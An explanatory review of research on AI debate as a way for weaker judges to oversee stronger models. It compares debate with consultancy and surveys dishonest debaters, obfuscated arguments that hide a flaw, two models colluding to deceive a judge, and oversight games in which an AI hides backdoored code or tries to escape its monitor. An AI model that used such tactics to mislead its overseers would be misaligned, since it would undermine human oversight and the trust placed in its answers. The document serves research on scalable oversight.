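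People's confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were right. When Khan and colleagues excluded every debate verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. The model judges were overconfident and were influenced by the order of the answers. In a quarter of the debates where swapping the answers reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, it was more than 98% confident both times. To reduce the effect of order, Khan and colleagues had the model judge every debate in both orders.

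### Does persuasiveness help the truth?

The result that gives the study its title concerns what happens as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of best-of-N sampling and self-criticism, in a tournament. They rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

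1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Each pair of debaters argued both sides of every question, so neither gained from being assigned the easier answer. On a rating scale that sets plain Claude 2.1 at 0, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling averaged 141 across the model judges, so it should win about 69% of its debates against plain Claude 2.1.

Each debater can also be rated separately for debates in which it argued for the right answer and those in which it argued for the wrong one. Debaters did better with the right answer, and the gap widened as their overall rating rose. When Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge's accuracy rose with the debater's rating. In consultancy, however, the judge was less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive, because the extra persuasiveness mostly helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer.

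This is the most encouraging evidence in the study for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A developer can compute the overall ratings from wins and losses without knowing the correct answers, and so could use them to improve debaters on questions nobody can check. Two smaller results also support the claim. Human judges were less accurate with much weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, and the trend held for two other judge models that had not helped to select the arguments.

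However, the evidence does not fully support the claim. Picking the best of 16 drafts puts much less pressure on a model than training it on millions of debates, and these results don't show what such training would do. The models had also learned to be helpful and honest, and often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues point out that a model that always conceded in this position would produce 100% accuracy, but the result would be uninformative. They reduced the problem by using the most tempting wrong answers and by giving both debaters nearly identical instructions, without telling either that its answer was wrong. They could not rule out that a model trying to deceive would defend wrong answers more successfully.

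### Why the result changed

Michael and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2022 results to the length of their debates, the judge's freedom to ask questions, and the larger gap in knowledge between debaters and judge. The 2024 experiments tested the first two explanations and provided little support for either.

In debates of up to six rounds, Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and a weak judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, got markedly worse after that. The second round that Parrish and colleagues added in 2022 didn't help either. Debaters may still lie less when the judge can always ask for another round, as judges could in the human debates of 2023. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts there came from judges who stopped after a single round, before anyone could expose a lie. Accuracy didn't measurably differ between people who could question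 the debaters and people who read a finished transcript, and model judges did slightly worse when they could ask questions.

Hiding the story from the judge matters far more. In 2022, judges had 90 seconds or five minutes to search the text and could answer about 70% or more of the questions on their own, so the arguments could help only by adding to that. Judges in 2023 and 2024 could not search the text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal therefore suspect, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), that some of the gains on QuALITY come from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. Results have been much more mixed when the judge sees everything, as the next section discusses.

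An experiment with the quotation tool supports this reading. Khan and colleagues compared ordinary debates, in which the models could both quote and argue, with debates in which they could only do one or the other. The model judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could make things up. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding arguments made it much less accurate. The arguments in the 2022 experiment had also lowered people's accuracy, though only slightly and not significantly. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

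Quotation may look more useful on QuALITY than it would elsewhere. *L-Eval* (2023), a later set of long-text tests that reuses some of the stories, notes that paragraphs taken from the text are enough to solve most QuALITY questions. Pang and colleagues asked their readers how much of the text each question needed, and for about 74% of the hard questions the answer was less than a third. A debater who finds the right paragraph can often settle such a question, but there might be no such paragraph for a question about an economic policy or a whole scientific literature.

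The debaters' skill explains why models failed in 2023 and succeeded in 2024. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling quoted more accurately than weaker debaters, and stronger debaters generally used longer verified quotations. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the models had become "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results". Poor quotation was still the most common cause of mistakes. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest model had chosen its evidence badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. Skill can't explain the null results of 2022, though, because the writers in those experiments were professionals whose arguments the researchers rated highly.

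The studies also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared the full debate with the same evidence alone. Michael and colleagues compared it with a consultant who might be lying, and Khan and colleagues added a judge who heard no one. The same debate can look useless in the first comparison and very useful in the others.

Kenton and colleagues later confirmed that judges who couldn't see the text were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone. Stronger debaters made their judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

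Michael and colleagues also warned that their judges were unusually easy to inform because they started with no opinion about the questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tests people with existing opinions on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The gain from debate is much smaller than on QuALITY, partly because these judges started with some knowledge.

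### Is consultancy a fair opponent?

Debate's lead over consultancy depends on the experimenters' choice to have the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy a worst case of training on human feedback, and it gives the judge the same even odds as a debate between one right and one wrong answer. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained in the ordinary way might be right much more than half the time.

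The comparison with debate depends on how often the consultant is right. Judges in the study were right in 74% of all human consultancies and 60% of the dishonest ones. If about half the sessions were honest, judges were right in roughly 88% of those. With a consultant who was right nine times out of ten, they would then be right about 85% of the time, as often as with debate. They would probably do better still once they learned that they could usually trust the consultant.

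Roger made a version of this objection in the online post *Open consultancy* (2024). He proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible. A scheming model, one that pursues hidden aims, would then lose reward whenever it chose an answer it could defend less convincingly. If the truth is usually easier to defend, the model would usually choose the truth, and a single consultant might do as well as two debaters.

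Khan replied that this assumes something that holds only in debate. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them would accept it. He argued that a judge who saw both would have to choose, and comparing them would expose the bad one. The image games with 36 cells, in which the consultant also chose its own answer, give some support to both positions. Stronger consultants made a frozen judge less accurate, as Khan would expect, but consultancy nearly matched debate once the judge was trained.

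The two agree that open consultancy works only if models still argue for what they believe after being trained to be as convincing as possible, which is hard to test without doing that training. Roger commented that when Kenton and colleagues let their models choose sides, the models simply argued for what they believed. It was an open question whether training would change that.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that oversight methods should be compared by how strongly they reward a model for telling the truth rather than deceiving, not by judge accuracy. The two measures give the same ranking for debate but not for consultancy, so the published comparisons are incorrect. By the new measure, consultancy did worse than a naive judge with no adviser. If that is right, beating consultancy is only weak evidence that a method helps the judge.

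Researchers have since tested debate against tougher baselines. In double consultancy, the judge hears two consultants defend opposite answers without replying to each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a review and experiment on how oversight methods interact with human bias, reports that this was the strongest baseline in the 2024 study that introduced it. The design closely resembles the one-turn debates of 2022, and like them it tests whether the debaters' replies to each other add anything.

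Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) still defend consultancy as a model of real life. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, they observe that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy, with one adviser and no opponent. Few such users have a chatbot that is wrong half the time, but on the questions debate is meant for, they could not know how often it is wrong.

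Elasky and colleagues consider forced consultancy artificially weak, so they compare debate with open consultancy. In their debates, one model proposes and defends its own solution, and a second may agree or disagree with it. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. For three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate beat open consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong solutions equally. For the other two, it made no difference.

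## Does debate help a judge who sees everything but knows less?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, explains the purpose of debate with the example of an AI system that drafts a contract of several thousand pages. The client's lawyers have every page, but even experts would need a very long time to check that the text does what the client wanted. If a second system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and quickly decide whether the flaw is real.

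Unlike the judges in the hidden-text experiments, the lawyers already have the page and need help seeing what follows from it. Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman systems to exceed people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They also doubt that a real supervisor would have anything like the tool that certifies quotations.

Experiments usually create a capability gap by having a weaker language model judge a stronger one, but DeepMind's agenda warns that a weak model may be unable to follow the argument, in which case its verdicts are mostly noise. The gap between two current models may also differ from the gap between a person and a superhuman system. The questions must be hard enough that ordinary human feedback would fail, yet easy enough for current models to debate. If the judge and debaters are the same model, there is no gap. *Debating with More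 Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested that case separately, to see whether a model can improve its own answers, and found that debate did poorly.

### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test, using 128 questions from each of nine collections and about five million calls to language models. Each question had two possible answers, the right one and a wrong one picked at random.

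| What the judge sees | Question sets |
|---|---|
| Question only; debaters also have a text | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation |
| Everything the debaters see | MMLU (school and college exams); TruthfulQA (questions that tempt models to repeat popular falsehoods); PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles); GPQA (graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics); GSM8K (school mathematics) |
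| Everything, including an image | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) |

The coding set used the same word problems as the mathematics set. A model wrote 32 short Python programs for each problem, and the researchers picked one that printed the right number and one that didn't. The judge had to decide which program was correct, so the task tests school arithmetic written as code and provides little evidence about real software.

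The debaters were two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They argued for three rounds, each time choosing the most persuasive of four drafts. Four models were each tested as the judge. Debate beat consultancy on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, which nobody had shown before. Whether debate also beat the judge answering alone depended on which model was judging.

| Judge | Ability compared with the debaters | Effect of debate, nothing hidden |
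|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | far weaker | less accurate than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | weaker | more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | weaker | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | the same model | less accurate than alone |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that the last row is little evidence about oversight because there is no gap. Of the two middle judges, one gained a little and the other gained nothing. The gain (p = 0.037) would not be significant after a strict correction for testing four judges. On the picture questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge, debate did not differ significantly from the judge alone.

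*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also concludes that, without an information gap, debate does not significantly beat asking the weak judge directly. It cites a 2024 experiment by Rein in which people with no coding experience judged models debating about code, and the results were mostly negative with these human judges too.

Changing the format made little difference. Three rounds were no better than one, and choosing among four drafts was no better than writing one. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict tended to lower its accuracy, possibly because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the transcript. The result about rounds matters most for the theory, because if debate worked as it does in the prime-counting game, each round would narrow the dispute to something easier to check, and a judge with three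 rounds should beat a judge with one.

Stronger debaters didn't help much either. All five debaters that Kenton and colleagues rated did better when they argued for the right answer. This advantage grew with the debater's skill on QuALITY, but it did not clearly grow on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge.

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate, partly because developers tune models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge an argument between two other models. Some training in judging might therefore improve the results.

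### The refutation that did not register

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, half from the logic puzzles and half from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this.

This is a problem for the central claim, because a correct refutation doesn't help if the judge can't recognise it. The judge here was also the same model as the debaters, not a weaker one.

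The TruthfulQA mistakes were more varied. Six of the 12 came from ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer, much as the dishonest side did with the iceberg in OpenAI's physics debates. In two others the honest debater argued badly, and in two the judge overlooked part of the question. One was another logical error, and the last involved a question that couldn't be settled without outside information.

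### When the model picks its own side

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the stronger model defends the answer it believes. They reused the existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. This gave them open consultancy and a matching *open debate*, in which an opponent argues for the other answer. On the questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the model's own answer was right 84% of the time.

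If a consultant is right 84% of the time, a judge can score 84% by always agreeing. Kenton and colleagues found something close to this, with judges accepting the consultant's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Such a judge is useless as a source of reward because it rewards right and wrong answers equally.

Adding an opponent made judges more sceptical. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate were slightly less accurate when the first model was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled for the strongest judge, but weaker judges were less accurate overall in debate. On overall accuracy alone, open consultancy therefore does as well as open debate or better, even though debate is much better at catching the errors a supervisor needs to catch.

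### How quickly does oversight fail as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the size of the gap matters. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it, and give each model a separate Elo rating for each role. They plot these ratings against the model's general ability, which they take from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models replied better. They expect a rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off once extra ability no longer helps.

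In Engels and colleagues' debate game, modelled on Kenton and colleagues' design, the judge plays the guard. On TruthfulQA, the judge's rating rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and the logic puzzles, but on BoolQ the ratings were mostly flat for both roles. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge can remain effective against very persuasive debaters. In another of their games, where a model hides malicious behaviour in a program and the guard must spot it, extra ability helped the attacker more than the guard.

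They then calculated how well *nested* oversight would work, in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together 81% of the time. With the best number of steps, and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the success rates were:

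| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (villagers must find a hidden killer) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames (an AI system tries to escape its monitor) | 9.4% |

With a 400-point lead, the stronger model would win about 91% of head-to-head votes. The rates fall further when the supervised system is even stronger.

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but the comparison may favor it. In Kenton and colleagues' design, a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. If success means the same thing here, debate's 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, whereas a guard in the other games has no such baseline. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other, and leave aside the possibility that two advanced systems cooperate to deceive the judge.

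### A critic who knows better than the judge

Debate without an information gap shows its clearest gains in Elasky and colleagues' comparison with open consultancy, which used 976 competition programming problems and the 120 evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers call the model that defends its own solution the proposer, and the copy that may disagree with it the critic.

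Elasky and colleagues scored judges on macro-F1 because plain accuracy rewards a judge who approves everything. The score for approving right solutions is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts right solutions that the judge approved, FP wrong solutions it approved, and FN right solutions it rejected. A matching score covers the rejection of wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, but its two scores are 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

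The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, how much debate added to the judge's macro-F1, and how often the judge did some checking of its own before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
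| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's objection, for example by running through the input that supposedly breaks the program. The gap in solving ability doesn't predict where debate helps. The debater led its judge by 8.5 points in the first row and by 8.7 in the fourth, yet only the first judge benefited.

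Both conditions held for the three pairings that gained, whose judges scored within three points of the critic's own score. Neither held for the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at spotting errors, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. Once a critic was present, that judge also mostly stopped checking and instead summarised what each side had said.

Most of the gain from debate came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected right ones about equally often. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed work. On the programming tasks, debate still did better than consultancy when a second consultant was added to match debate's computation.

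The rule rests on only five pairings, and the researchers call it a hypothesis. With a simpler instruction to the judge, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points, though it remained significant. The benefit came from one independent criticism, and the exchange of arguments that followed added almost nothing. When the judge saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening, its verdicts matched those from the full debate 94–99% of the time in the successful pairings. Like Kenton and colleagues' result on rounds, this gives little support to the idea that a judge needs a long debate to reach the truth.

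### Cooperating instead of competing

Weak judges may be unable to referee an argument between experts. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from human mediation and has the experts try to settle the argument themselves. Two models that have given different answers look for the "crux", the premise or step on which they disagree. After each turn, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then answers.

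Jiang and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They drew questions from GPQA, from a larger set of graduate-level questions called SuperGPQA, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering more than 100 subjects. They kept 620 questions on which exactly one model in a pair was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the paired models. In the debate condition, the paired models had to keep their original answers.

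| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Judge after cooperative resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger of the two models, no judge | 64.6% |

The judges scored much higher after debate than alone, but their average was no higher than the 50% they would get by tossing a coin between the two answers on offer. On average, they gained nothing from the arguments beyond a shorter list of options. However, GPT-4o-mini scored between 64% and 69% on GPQA after debate, and both judges scored well under 50% on Humanity's Last Exam.

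Cooperation did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, but it left the judge little to decide. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Cooperation therefore works about as well as the models' own discussion. It does slightly worse than trusting the better model, so a supervisor who could tell which model was better would not need either method.

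Jiang and colleagues assume that both models report their reasoning honestly, and they warn of "agreement traps" in which the two settle on a wrong answer. Two deceptive models could mislead the judge by agreeing with each other. Competition is supposed to prevent this, so cooperative resolution can replace debate only when honesty is not in doubt. Cooperation is also less useful with a better judge. With the stronger judges that Jiang and colleagues tried for one pair of models, debate beat cooperation by about three points, which fits the 2019 prediction that debate amplifies only judges above some threshold of ability.

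### Judges who start out wrong

A judge can also see everything, follow the argument and still get the answer wrong because of what they already believe. Irving and colleagues raised this problem of belief bias in 2018 and suggested majority votes and the selection and training of judges as remedies. DeepMind's agenda raises the same problem for ordinary human feedback. Raters may prefer answers that match their own views, and models trained on those ratings learn to flatter them.

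In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the 2025 study of COVID-19 claims, debate made the judges more accurate overall. They included people with mainstream views and people with sceptical ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people and AI models as judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, about supersonic passenger flight, the true statement is that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it concerned only exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably believe the false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of at most 100 words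 each.

The study had 507 human participants across five conditions, and about half of those in each condition started with the wrong general belief. Each person judged a single debate or consultancy, choosing a statement before and after. Debate corrected far more people than it misled, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Accuracy did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

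The final accuracy is still only 57.6% on a choice between two statements, and the debate group had started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. More encouragingly, confident verdicts were more often right. Among the people who judged debates alone or in groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence.

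The same debates helped models much less consistently.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose, while that of Gemma, a small open model, fell to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, but the drop was not significant at the usual 5% level. It fell about as far after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

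Most of these models already knew the answers, presumably from their training data, so they had little room to improve. To create something like belief bias, Carro and colleagues told models to hold a true or a false general belief and to revise it only if the debate gave strong reasons. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after, so the debate seems to have strengthened that belief. GPT-5.2 also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Over true and false beliefs together, Gemini improved by about ten points and GPT-4o by seven. Both gains were significant, so the paper's title is somewhat too sweeping.

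The instruction itself makes these results harder to interpret. A model told to speak from a mistaken point of view but abandon it for good reasons may keep it because it is following the first instruction. The 2025 study used a similar method and got the opposite result. According to Carro and colleagues, its model judges with assigned personas outperformed both people and models without personas.

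### Would more judges help?

Majority voting magnifies whatever tendency the judges have, so it worsens a bias that most of them share. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 35%.

Carro and colleagues found that human judges' accuracy under majority voting rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by confidence gave 65.3%, the highest figure for any human condition. Most of the gain comes from the debates, though. Both methods combined verdicts that people had already given individually, and individual verdicts in what seems to be much the same pool were right 61.3% of the time. Compared with that figure, majority voting may have added one percentage point and confidence weighting four. Letting people discuss the debate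 with each other afterwards added nothing.

Model panels behaved differently. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. A copy holding the minority view often gave in, and when consensus wasn't required, copies that were right gave in more often (25.8%) than copies that were wrong (17.7%). Seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more copies to a panel helps little. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly raise accuracy in any format.

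Carro and colleagues suggest that the behaviour of the identical copies could be evidence against the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That inference seems weak, because the judges were discussing a finished debate among themselves and none was rewarded for exposing another's error.

### Can a model stand in for a person?

Researchers use model judges mainly because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. But the results suggest that a weaker model is a poor substitute for a less knowledgeable person, for at least three reasons.

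A person who has never read about supersonic flight starts near chance and can learn from a debate. A model has probably read about it already, and may instead be weak at following a chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues think this explains why model judges improved so much on hidden stories, where they could not know the answer, and so little here. Even if debate doesn't help a model that already knows the facts, it may still help a person who is new to them.

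Model judges also differ from each other. The same debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered Gemma's, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiment some judges checked a critic's objection while others only reported it. The result of an experiment with one model judge therefore depends on how that judge behaves as well as on debate. Before anyone uses debate to assign rewards, Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

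Bias is even harder to imitate. Human belief bias comes from convictions, but a model told to be mistaken may instead respond to the wording of the instruction.

People won't necessarily do better. Rein's judges, who couldn't code, gained little from debates about code. Carro and colleagues' questions depend on unfamiliar facts and need no long chain of reasoning, so their result doesn't show that people could follow a debate about a difficult proof. The human evidence on capability gaps is limited, and it differs between questions of fact and questions of reasoning.

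Irving and colleagues proposed a judge model trained on human verdicts, but the judges in these experiments were general-purpose models without that training. As the next step, Kenton and colleagues proposed training judges on debates and comparing them with people. Carro and colleagues' results make that comparison more urgent, since a judge trained to imitate people would also learn their biases.

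## Can a dishonest debater hide a flaw that nobody can find?

Even if the judge has no biases and never misjudges a step, the wrong side can win when the honest debater doesn't know which step to point at. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that in OpenAI's physics debates between people, a debater with the wrong answer could often build an argument that both sides knew was flawed, although neither could say where the flaw was. They called this an obfuscated argument. The researchers' revised rules had dealt with evasive answers and shifting definitions, but not with this problem.

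An argument is obfuscated in their sense when all of the following hold:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of wrong steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a search without clues would probably miss those steps.
- Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

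### One bad step in a thousand

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must hold for the answer to follow. One step is wrong. Bob has solved the problem another way, so he knows her answer is false. But each step would take him a long time to check, and none looks more doubtful than the rest, so he challenges one at random. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the judge finds that the step is correct and Alice wins, so training on this question would almost always reward the lie.

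The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments. Alice might instead be honest, with 1,000 correct steps, while Bob falsely insists that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge would again see a long argument, an opponent with a vague doubt, and one checked step that turns out to be fine. Any rule that makes the dishonest Alice lose also makes the honest Alice lose, unless the judge checks most of the steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that the debaters may then as well write out their whole proofs and let a checker read them.

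Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has smaller factors. Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number X of suitable size and argues that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if her opponent, Bob, could always tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a real judge. Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it, so finding no mistake in his argument is stronger evidence than finding none in hers.

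Other obfuscated arguments are harder to recognise, and they are easy to make. Alice picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends both statements in the same way. In formal logic, she can defend a false statement F by taking a statement A with a 50% chance of being true and asserting "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, whether or not A is true. With a slight variation, she can keep splitting the claims so that each false claim yields one true and one false part, and each true claim yields two true parts. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is false.

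The evidence that this works outside logic comes from the team's own physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, a liar could build such an argument for every physics question they studied. They had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, so a different physicist might have spotted the flaws.

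Honest arguments were also hard to judge. The team wrote out two of them less than halfway, and each already had about 30 claims. The two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points at the ends of the branches, such as nearly 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim.

A reader of the post suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that the reasons for suspecting an argument may be hard to defend in a debate. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, but they can't turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

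### Why equal strength is not enough

The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and obfuscated arguments work when debaters lack it. In the prime-counting game, Bob always knows which half of the range contains the false count because he can compute it. If he couldn't, the game would give him no way to find out. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA. These are problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a fast checker can verify using random numbers, with a small chance of error. They had hoped debate would work for all of PSPACE, or even NEXP with cross-examination.

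Irving and colleagues relied on the debaters being about equally strong. Since both are copies of one model, neither should be able to tell a lie that the other can't refute. But building an obfuscated argument takes much less effort than finding its flaw, so an equally strong opponent can still fail. The 2018 paper also proposed letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". But Bob already knows that Alice is lying, and he can't find the flaw by reading her activations because she doesn't know where it is either.

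### Steps that involve chance

Irving and colleagues had already found a different gap in their own scheme. Debaters can check a long computation by repeatedly halving it until they disagree about one step, but this fails if the steps are random. For example, Alice and Bob might debate how a simulation of 1,000 coin tosses typically ends. Alice presents a run in which every toss comes up heads, which has a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹. No matter how Bob narrows the dispute, he arrives at a single toss that came up heads, which the judge has no reason to reject.

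The 2018 paper considers several solutions. One is to fix all the random numbers in advance as part of the question. The theorem then holds, but the authors doubted that real models could learn to play the resulting game, especially where tiny changes have large effects. Bob could also point to a figure that reveals the fraud, such as the number of heads, but they didn't believe that such a figure always exists. Or he could present another plausible run with a different ending, but a liar could do the same against a typical run, so this wouldn't settle the debate. The authors left the problem open.

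### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed both problems with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater's effort and the judge's effort must both stay small. They treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions, and an argument as a list of T steps, each small enough for a person to judge.

1. Alice writes out all T steps.
2. Bob reads them and names one that he believes is wrong.
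3. The judge checks only that step.

For this version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater needs about T log T units of work, while the judge needs a fixed number of human answers however large T is. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They regard this condition as a formal version of the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

Bob can now find the one bad step in 1,000, because a person could judge each step, and Bob can predict what the person would say and check them all. The RSA trick fails because Alice can't write out her argument. She would have to rule out possible factors of up to about 300 digits one at a time, and no computer could finish the list.

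Random steps need a longer procedure.

1. Alice states the probability p that the next outcome is "yes", given everything so far.
2. Each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.5.
3. The outcome is "yes" if the result is no larger than p, and "no" otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate at any step and object that Alice's p is wrong. The judge then estimates the true probability from many human answers, and Alice loses if she is too far off.
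5. If Bob never objects, the last outcome is the answer.

Alice can no longer choose 1,000 heads, because the sum is random as long as one of the two numbers is.

Human judgement is handled in the same way. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

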